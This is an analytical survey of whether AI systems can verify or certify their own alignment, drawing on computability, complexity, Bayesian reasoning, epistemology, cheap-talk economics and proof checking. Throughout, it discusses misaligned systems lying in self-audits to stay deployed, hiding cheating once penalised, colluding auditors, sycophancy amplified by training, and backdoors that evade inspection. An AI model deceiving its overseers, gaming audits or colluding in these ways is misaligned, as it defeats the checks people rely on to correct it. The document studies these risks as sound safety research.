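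The corollary therefore does not show that self-examination has any special weakness. It rules out a procedure that is right "over all admissible agents", whereas an agent certifying itself needs to be right only about itself. The theorem behind the corollary also has a gap, because Majumdar's agents must keep within fixed limits on time and computation, while the proof of Rice's theorem depends on programs like N that may run for ever. Majumdar gives no separate argument for agents with such limits. The paper's conclusion that self-improvement schemes based on self-certification are "ill-posed" is stronger than the corollary supports.

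### One network is not every program

The main reply to these results is that they concern verifiers that have to be right about every program. Each verifier gets at least one program wrong, but there is no program that all verifiers get wrong, because for any program, either a verifier that passes everything or one that fails everything is right.

That verdict would be worthless, because nobody would have a reason to believe it. A proof could give developers a reason, and proofs exist for many particular programs. Gödel's theorem implies that some true claims about programs have no proof in a given theory, but it doesn't imply that these include the claims developers care about.

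Melo and colleagues proved that no method works for an arbitrary model, but they write that engineers can choose which models to build. If engineers start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of models that have it too. In one of the paper's designs, the judge checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a stock reply that passes. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge whatever the network computes. The drug pump with a capped dose works on the same principle. However, nobody knows how to write such a judge for alignment.

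Undecidability also disappears if the system is finite. A standard network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts, and if its inputs are limited in length, checking all of them is possible in principle. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models. They have limited context windows and numerical precision, whereas the theorem concerns systems that can carry out any computation, however much memory it needs.

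Agents are less straightforward because they run a model in a loop, where each output can lead to another step. Melo and colleagues point out that such a loop may never end, even though each run of the model does. A cap on the number of steps solves this. A real computer's memory is finite anyway, but a single megabit has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues would like designers to aim for limits closer to 2^80.

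In practice, finiteness may not help much. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions, each with a correct answer, but no computer could work through them all. A language model has far more possible prompts than that, so any feasible check has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

### How the cases multiply

The structure of neural networks makes it possible to reason about many inputs together. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Fixing which ReLUs are on reduces the whole network to a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find.

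Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLUs, a = ReLU(x − y) and b = ReLU(y − x), and its output is a + b. Suppose a verifier has to establish that the output never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs but only four cases:

| a | b | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x is greater than y | x − y, at most 1 |
| off | on | y is greater than x | y − x, at most 1 |
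| off | off | x equals y | 0 |
| on | on | never | none |

The output is never more than 1, so the claim is true. Looking at each ReLU separately would take less computation. Since x − y is at most 1, so is a, and the same reasoning applies to b, so the output is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to establish the claim, because it ignores that a and b are never both positive. A verifier that used only this method would be sound but not complete.

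Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 combinations of on and off, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Here the question is whether some input makes the network break a rule, and the evidence is that input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so although a cleverer method might not need to go through every case, a fast one that worked for all ReLU networks would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

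"Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems with a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though the question was still open in early December 2026. If they are different, no fast method can verify every ReLU network.

An auditor who finds an input that breaks the rule can show it to others as proof of a violation. Certifying alignment requires proving that no such input exists, and most computer scientists suspect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof. Yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence form a class called coNP. The question "Is this system safe?" fits this description because an input that breaks the rule is evidence for "no". *The Alignment Trap* (2025) puts the verification of sufficiently expressive AI systems among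 the hardest problems in coNP.

Small layers do not make networks easy to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer, and found that verifying a single pass through one is already NP-complete. They also considered feeding the network's output back in as its next input, over and over, and asking whether the numbers ever enter a forbidden region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of passes:

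- With a limit written in tally marks, so that the number of passes is no greater than the length of the question, the problem is NP-complete.
- With a limit written as an ordinary number, a few digits can allow an enormous number of passes. The problem is then complete for a larger class, NEXP, and has no fast general method even if P equals NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

One of these narrow networks can simulate any computer program, given the right starting numbers. This complicates the reply that a developer needs to verify only one network, because no method can answer every question about where even this one will end up. However, the simulation requires unlimited precision because it stores a program's entire memory in the digits of a single number, and real hardware rounds numbers off.

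Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends only to the one with the highest score. It considers the problem of deciding whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any text, of any length. If "accepts" means "misbehaves on", this is the question of whether a trigger exists. The paper proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. It also follows that no method can solve every case quickly, even if P equals NP.

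The problem is so hard because a transformer whose size grows only modestly with N can count to 2^(2^N), and the shortest text it accepts may be about that many tokens long. For N = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. It is just as hard to decide whether two transformers accept the same texts, which an auditor might want to know after somebody edits a model. The result holds even if the transformer works with fixed precision, but it depends on allowing texts of unlimited length. If developers cap the length of prompts, any trigger must fit within the cap, and anyone who is given the trigger can check it by running the model. The search for a trigger is then no harder than the hardest problems in NP.

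### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. A program that splits the problem into cases can be sound and complete, but may take exponential time. Methods that calculate bounds without splitting are sound and fast, but fail to certify some safe networks. A program that always prints "aligned" is complete and fast, but not sound. For a certificate, giving up completeness makes the most sense. Some aligned systems would then fail certification, and their developers would have to redesign them or find a better proof.

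Agarwal supports this trilemma with two arguments. The first is that verifying networks is NP-hard. The second, a statistical argument, is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might agree on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish them, so a sound verifier that relied on those tests would have to reject both.

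But θ is a parameter of the system, so a verifier that can read the parameters can see whether θ is 0.04 or 0.06 without running any tests. The statistical argument applies to verifiers that learn about a system only from its outputs, and examining the weights is meant to avoid that restriction. The trilemma still holds for a verifier that reads weights, because NP-hardness is enough to show that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. For standard networks, though, this version of the trilemma assumes that P ≠ NP, whereas Agarwal presents the statistical barrier as one that would remain even if P = NP.

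### Checking one's reading of the rules

Before a system can judge whether it follows its rules, it has to interpret them. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks how hard it is for a system to check that its interpretation is consistent. In Young's example, the rules tell an assistant to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings:

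- "Helpful" means either giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data with outsiders or not recording conversations.

Some of these meanings conflict. An assistant that gives users what they ask for needs the conversation history, so it cannot avoid recording conversations. An assistant that actively corrects misconceptions will sometimes go against a user's request, so for that assistant "helpful" must mean serving the user's best interests. Of the eight combinations, five satisfy both constraints. With 30 terms instead of three, there would be more than a billion combinations.

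Young proves that deciding whether a consistent interpretation exists is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two values into the term's two meanings, and each condition into a constraint on meanings. A fast method for deciding whether a consistent interpretation exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

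Young calls the problem self-verification, but a lawyer interpreting the same rules would face the same search. Even a consistent interpretation may not be the one intended by whoever wrote the rules. The assistant in the example has five consistent interpretations to choose from, and its behavior would depend on which it chose. Young conjectures that it is harder still to check whether all the consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety.

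Young also suggests that if a system responds quickly to a complicated set of rules, it cannot have checked its interpretation completely. That would be true of the hardest sets of rules, but a system can check eight combinations almost instantly, and existing programs often solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. Young answers that safety depends on the worst case, because adversaries look for it, as people do when they write prompts to get around a model's restrictions. This seems right about prompts. But developers write the rules, and they can follow Young's advice to make them overlap as little as possible, so that a system can interpret one rule without reconsidering all the others.

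### Hard in general, easy in particular

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Similarly, nobody can calculate perfect play from the opening position in chess, but many players can prove that a particular position is mate in two.

Katz and colleagues designed their verifier, also called Reluplex, to delay splitting into cases for as long as possible. It first ignores the ReLUs and solves the linear part of the problem. It then uses the solution to derive bounds, which often show that a particular ReLU is always on or always off for the inputs in question. Each ReLU settled this way halves the number of remaining cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the method often does not need to split on ReLUs at all.

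The team tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Reluplex proved several properties of these networks, including that small changes to certain inputs would not change the system's advice. It could not have done this by checking all 2 × 10^90 combinations. The networks were tiny and the properties precisely stated, so the result is only weak evidence that anyone could verify a language model's alignment. But it does show that NP-completeness is not a reason to give up on verifying a particular network.

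The difficulty of a self-audit would depend partly on how the network was produced. A misaligned system that influenced its own training, or designed its successor, might try to make the resulting network hard to verify, which ordinary training does not aim to do. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can hide a behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find.

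### Supervisors of supervisors

An outside verifier faces the same hardness results as a system that audits itself. It may have more computing power, but in the worst case each additional ReLU doubles the work, so doubling the computing power lets it check a network with only one more ReLU. An outsider might still be more honest than the system it checks, and developers could have another system check the outsider, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a chain never produces a guarantee.

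Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could decide whether any one finite system is safe, but adds that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody could certify a system for every possible configuration of finite hardware. These results lead to the same trilemma as Agarwal's without the statistical argument. But a developer only needs a certificate for the configurations the system will run on.

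Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any program. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. This again follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status is itself a property of a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

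That does not follow, because the theorem again concerns a method that works for every program. Suppose the drug pump rewrote its dosing rules every night but could not alter the last step, which caps the dose. Its behaviour could keep changing indefinitely, and the same short proof would cover every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the theorem, while somewhat limiting its ability to improve itself. Under the paper's definition, such a system is no longer general, so the disagreement is partly about whether a general system must be free to rewrite everything, including the parts that keep it safe.

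The argument about supervisors is a dilemma. If a supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it will miss some misbehaviour. If it is strong enough to follow everything the system does, it must also be a general AI system, and its reliability will be just as impossible to certify. Another supervisor would have the same problem, so every finite chain of supervisors has an uncertified system at the top. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to several proposals for using AI systems to oversee others, including having them debate each other.

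Both sides of the dilemma rest on doubtful assumptions. To show that weak supervisors miss bad behaviour, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a program that behaves well on every input the supervisor tests and badly on all the others. This works only against a supervisor that judges by a finite sample of behaviour. A supervisor that reads the pump's code can prove, without testing any inputs, that the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams. Such a supervisor can be far simpler than the system it checks.

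The theorem assumes that every strong supervisor keeps modifying itself. The paper's reason is that a supervisor must be able to carry out any computation to follow a system that can. But a program can have that ability without rewriting itself, and developers could freeze a supervisor before using it. The frozen supervisor might still be misaligned, but the theorem does not cover whether one fixed program is aligned.

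Part of the regress remains. In any finite chain of supervisors, no other member checks the one at the top, so people need some other reason to trust it. If it is an AI system as capable as the one at the bottom, they still have the original problem, but if it is a short, fixed program that only checks proofs, they can read all of it.

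## What a report from a possibly misaligned auditor is worth

Suppose none of the limits on proof and computation applied, and an AI system could read its own weights perfectly. It audits itself and reports that it is aligned. Its overseers cannot repeat the audit, so the report is all they have. How much they should believe it depends on how often aligned and misaligned systems would each give this report.

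### What the verdict does to the odds

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, turns those two rates into an answer. Let A be the claim that the system is aligned and R the event that it reports "aligned". P(A | R), the probability of A given R, is then

P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | not A) P(not A)]

Take some invented numbers. Testing has left the overseers 90 per cent confident that the system is aligned. An aligned system reports "aligned" 95 per cent of the time and otherwise raises a false alarm, because even a perfect reader of weights has to judge whether what it finds is a fault. Out of 2,000 such systems, 1,800 are aligned, and 1,710 of those report "aligned". The rest depends on the 200 misaligned ones:

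- If they are candid, only 20 per cent of them, or 40, wrongly report "aligned". Then 1,710 of the 1,750 systems that pass are aligned, and the overseers' confidence should rise to 97.7 per cent.
- If they are strategic, saying whatever will get them approved, 95 per cent of them, or 190, report "aligned". Then 1,710 of the 1,900 that pass are aligned, which is 90 per cent, exactly what the overseers believed before.

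The overseers learn nothing from a verdict that aligned and strategic systems give equally often. A pass could even count against the system. If strategic systems never raised false alarms and passed 99 per cent of the time, a pass should slightly lower the overseers' confidence that the system is aligned, to 89.6 per cent.

In practice, the overseers would not know whether a misaligned system was candid or strategic. Suppose half of the misaligned systems are candid and half are strategic. Then 20 candid and 95 strategic systems pass, and confidence in alignment rises to 93.7 per cent. The whole improvement comes from removing candid systems, since the chance of having a strategic one rises slightly, from 5 per cent before the audit to 5.2 per cent after it.

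### Why a misaligned system might report "aligned"

A misaligned auditor may falsely report that it is aligned, most obviously because it is lying. A system with a goal its overseers would object to is more likely to achieve that goal if they keep it running, so it has a reason to say it is aligned. It would need some understanding of what the audit is for, but it wouldn't need to be hostile towards them.

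A system can also be sincere and wrong if the fault that distorted its goals also distorted its judgement of them. For example, a medical assistant whose training rewarded it for pleasing patients might read its weights and correctly find a strong disposition to agree with whatever patients want. If training also taught it that good care means giving patients what they want, it will count this disposition as a sign of alignment. A lie detector would not catch the error, because the assistant believes its own report, and a second model trained with the same rewards would make the same mistake. The overseers would do better to ask the assistant what it found and judge for themselves whether that is a sign of alignment.

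Sincere errors may also depend on when in training the audit takes place. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models acquired a trained preference long before they learned to report it faithfully.

Developers can make self-audits unreliable by how they respond to them. If they reward a model whenever its self-audit comes back clean, they reinforce whatever produces clean audits. The model might develop better goals, but it might instead learn to hide bad ones or avoid looking for them.

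*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of training on human feedback, in which the model's new probability for each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. The paper proves that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the model's original answers. Suppose a model originally calls itself aligned in half its answers, and raters give those answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β = 3, the multiplier for those answers is about 20, so their share rises to 20/21, or 95 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's goals, so training would produce the same 95 per cent in an aligned model and a misaligned one. The model's report would then be worthless as evidence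 of alignment, even if no one intended to deceive.

Language models' denials of consciousness seem to have a similar origin. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that the standard denial was almost absent from the vast body of text used in the first phase of training the open models studied, but common in the small set of example dialogues used afterwards. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence for an inner state only if it is about the speaker and the state helped to cause it. By that standard, a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the leading systems may differ, but example dialogues could just as easily teach a model to say "I am aligned".

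A model can also behave honestly because it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. Researchers taught some copies that the grader rewarded honesty while the company's leadership wanted tasks completed, and taught other copies the reverse. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke an explicit promise only 9 per cent of the time, far less than when it believed the opposite. Beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version. A model like the late one might report its faults accurately for as long as it expected to be rewarded for it.

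### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known version of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the network has to represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is to get the network to report this latent knowledge.

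The natural approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A direct translator converts the network's own picture of events into human terms.
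- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and says that.

In the training scenarios the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account, concludes that the AI would choose between the two "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". The reporters differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

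The diamond question is easier than the one a self-audit has to answer. Christiano and colleagues chose it partly because it concerns the outside world rather than what the AI is trying to do. A reporter on a system's own goals could also learn either to describe those goals or to describe what the auditors would conclude from the evidence they can see. To train it, people would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew.

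Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they found a plausible counterexample. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Much of the work since then has been experimental, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several strands of it. Some researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, and have used them to recover correct answers from models whose output was wrong. Others train a second network to describe activations in words. The paper's own method trains an extra personality into the model itself, where it has direct access to the model's internal states.

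The results are encouraging but incomplete. *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that found latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, and had another model try to discover the secret. Many of their techniques beat simple baselines, and the most effective ones used the model's text, not its activations.

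In experiments like these, researchers know the right answer and can score the method. But a human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe, would pass any test whose answers people can work out for themselves. Good scores therefore do not show whether a reporter is a human simulator or is reporting what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get round this by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. That relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator nobody can supply.

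### Vouching for oneself

Philosophers have long asked what a source's word about its own reliability is worth. A man asked whether he is honest would say yes either way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man that question.

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines arguments that defend a source of belief with premises drawn from that same source. For example, someone might argue that eyesight is reliable by collecting cases in which people thought they saw a goldfinch outside the window and were right. But checking that they were right requires somebody to look out of the window. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion, provided people can be justified in trusting their eyes without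 first showing that eyes are reliable. It could not rationally persuade anyone who doubted eyesight, because that person would doubt the premises too. Overseers who ask an AI system to certify its own alignment are in a similar position, since their reason for asking is that they are unsure whether to trust it.

Overseers could still learn something from the report if reliabilists are right that, roughly, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. If the system is aligned and reports accurately, overseers who believe the report would be justified, even if they cannot tell that they are.

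The philosopher Jonathan Vogel attacked this view in 2000 with the story of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and counts the reading as correct. After many days she infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Hardly anyone thinks she has learned this, but reliabilism implies that she has if the gauge works. A developer would make the same mistake by counting a model's past self-audits as correct because the model had reported no problems.

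Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that one thing wrong with Roxanne's method is that she cannot lose. An investigation of a claim is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows that the investigation will not provide justification for rejecting it.
3. The investigator knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will provide justification for believing it.

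Titelbaum thinks that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification lets a test support a claim if the test could not have counted against it. In his example, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is one and convincing inventions if he is not. The king learns nothing even if every story is true, because he would have heard similar stories from a jester who was not a ladies' man. An audit has the same defect if the system conducting it will report "aligned" whatever it finds. Titelbaum also asks readers to imagine a dashboard light whose only function is to indicate that all the dashboard lights are working, and to consider what it would take for that light to be reliable.

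Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises whenever a theory lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source is reliable. Requiring that reason first would avoid the problem, but then people would need another source to establish the reliability of each one, and they might end up knowing nothing. This is a serious worry about eyesight and memory, which nobody can do without. It is less serious here, because overseers can learn about an AI system in other ways and can insist on an independent check without doubting everything.

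A different verifier helps only if the overseers have some reason to trust it. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines Raymond visiting an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. If the three kinds are equally common, the answer should raise Raymond's confidence that the stranger is a knight from a third to 40 per cent, because it rules out half the fools but none of the knaves.

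Barnett argues that the problem extends beyond self-reference, because Raymond has no reason to trust anything else the stranger says either. If that is right, a second model that the overseers have no reason to trust can't vouch for the first any better than the first can vouch for itself. Raymond could expose a knave, who always lies, by asking whether two and two make four. A strategic AI system is harder to catch because it can answer truthfully whenever the questioner can check.

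### Costless messages

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when a message is free to send and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed sender can convey to a receiver with different preferences. They found that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the messages can be.

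Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a numerical version, and the sender in it could be an AI system. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the amount of autonomy that is safe to give the system. Only the system knows θ, and beforehand every value is equally likely. The overseers want to grant θ, the system wants θ + b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount granted and the amount it wants. If the overseers believed any number they heard, the system would overstate θ by b, so they cannot take its word.

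With b = 0.1, they can manage at most two messages. The system reports "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the overseers respond with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A system with θ = 0.3 prefers a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it is indifferent between the messages. Systems below 0.3 do better with "low" and those above do better with "high", so no system gains by lying. Once b reaches 0.25, however, no message carries any information.

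Certifying alignment resembles a yes-or-no decision, and a strategic system wants approval whether or not it is aligned. Wolitzky notes that if the sender of a message always wants the same one of two actions, the message is uninformative in every equilibrium. An aligned system may want its overseers to know the truth, but a strategic system can send any message an aligned one can.

A self-interested sender can still be informative about matters in which it has no stake. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two products earns the same whichever one the buyer takes, so it can credibly reveal which is better. Similarly, a misaligned system might give good advice about which of two unrelated bugs to fix first. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since even a slight preference between the products could determine what the seller says.

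Consulting two auditing models can also help. If both know the truth, and overseers can respond to any disagreement with an action both models dislike, such as shutting them both down, there is an equilibrium in which both are honest. But there are also uninformative equilibria, and two misaligned models could avoid the shutdown by both reporting "aligned".

### Confessions and evidence

Many misaligned systems may not be strategic, which would weaken the case against self-reports. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow data also described themselves as more harmful. The paper warns that a model capable of strategic deception might not describe itself this way. Even when a model isn't strategic, how well its self-description matches its behaviour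 can depend on the subject of its training data, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found.

If only a few misaligned systems are candid, a confession can be informative even though a denial provides almost no evidence of alignment. The table uses the same invented rates as before and assumes a 10 per cent chance of misalignment before the audit.

| Share of misaligned systems that are candid | Chance of misalignment after "aligned" | Chance of misalignment after "misaligned" |
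|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3% | 64% |
| Half | 6.3% | 49% |
| One in ten | 9.3% | 22% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

If one misaligned system in ten is candid, a pass barely changes the probability that a system is misaligned, but a confession more than doubles it. Out of 2,000 systems, 200 of them misaligned, 20 would be candid and 180 strategic. Sixteen of the candid systems would confess, along with 9 of the strategic ones and 90 of the 1,800 aligned ones, so most confessions would still be false alarms. If false alarms were rarer, a confession would be stronger evidence of misalignment.

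The economics of cheap talk also gives some reason to believe confessions. A sender who wants to seem better than it is has little reason to pretend to be the worst type, so a receiver can believe it when it admits to being that type. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) uses a condition based on this idea to choose among equilibria, and shows that the condition can follow if some senders are honest by nature or if senders lose something by lying. A strategic AI system might still confess to a small fault to make its other answers more believable.

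Developers can easily destroy this source of information by punishing systems for what they admit. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models a system that receives some tasks it cannot solve. It can cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report the problem. In the paper's example, concealed cheating starts as 1 per cent of behaviour but comes to dominate on the unsolvable tasks once developers penalise the cheating they detect. Honest reports prevail only if the reward for them is above a threshold, which is 0.87 with one monitor and 0.70 with three independent ones. The example assumes that the system knows which tasks it can solve.

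A report is worth more if it points to evidence that the overseers can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Silence is then informative. If a used-car dealer could easily show a buyer the service record and doesn't, the buyer will assume that the record is bad. Overseers could likewise assume that evidence is unfavorable if they knew a system had it and the system refused to show it. But they could not conclude that a system was misaligned because it had no proof of its good intentions, since nobody yet knows what such a proof would look like.

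For a narrower claim, such as the cap on the drug pump's dose, the sender's motives don't matter if it supplies a proof that the overseers can check.

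## Certificates that can be checked without trusting their author

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Anyone with a pen can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 may need many attempts to find the two factors, and the difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get longer. The result of the check doesn't depend on who found the factors or what their motives were.

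*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a prover that may take exponentially long to find a proof and a verifier that checks it in much less time, without asking the prover anything. In a self-audit, the system under suspicion could be the prover. A deceptive system can claim to be aligned, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement if the axioms and rules are sound. The people relying on the certificate then have to trust only the verifier, which can be a program short enough for them to read.

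### A proof too long to read

In August 2026, a team of AI agents completed a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Most of the mathematics was already known. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. His published proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

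Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small core program does the final check. Experts therefore don't have to read the 13 million lines, which no group of them could do carefully enough. Even if the agents had made many mistakes or tried to cheat, a false theorem would have got through only if the core program had a bug.

Readers still have to check what the agents proved and what they assumed. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that no such gaps remained and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Another program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. This comparison was needed because a slight difference in one definition could have meant that the agents proved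 something that only looked like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same work, told The Next Web that the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The second point matters for certificates because, if AI systems can write very long proofs cheaply, a proof's length is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

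### Programs that come with proofs

The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software in 1996. They wanted an operating system to be able to run small programs from strangers in its core, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. An example is a filter that picks out certain packets of data from a network. Their solution, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

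1. The machine's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet it receives.
2. The filter's author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's machine works out from the program's code exactly which statement has to be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. The machine runs the program only if the proof establishes that statement.

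The machine derives the statement to be proved itself, so a dishonest author cannot attach a valid proof of something else. If somebody alters the program in transit, the machine rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

A neural network could come with a proof that it satisfies a stated policy, and could even have written the proof itself. But the proof would show only that the network satisfies that policy. For example, a packet filter can have a valid proof that it obeys memory rules and still select the wrong packets.

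### Checking by asking questions

Most computer scientists suspect that a network can be safe on every input without there being any short written proof of it. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed letting the verifier ask the prover questions, a method they called an interactive proof.

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that his two pens, which look identical to him, are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her the pens and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she always knows, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe her, although he still cannot see the difference.

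The coin is essential because, if she could predict the swaps, she could answer correctly even if the pens were identical. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool for checking hardware and software designs, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier behaves randomly. It then adds a great deal. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 result that there is an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

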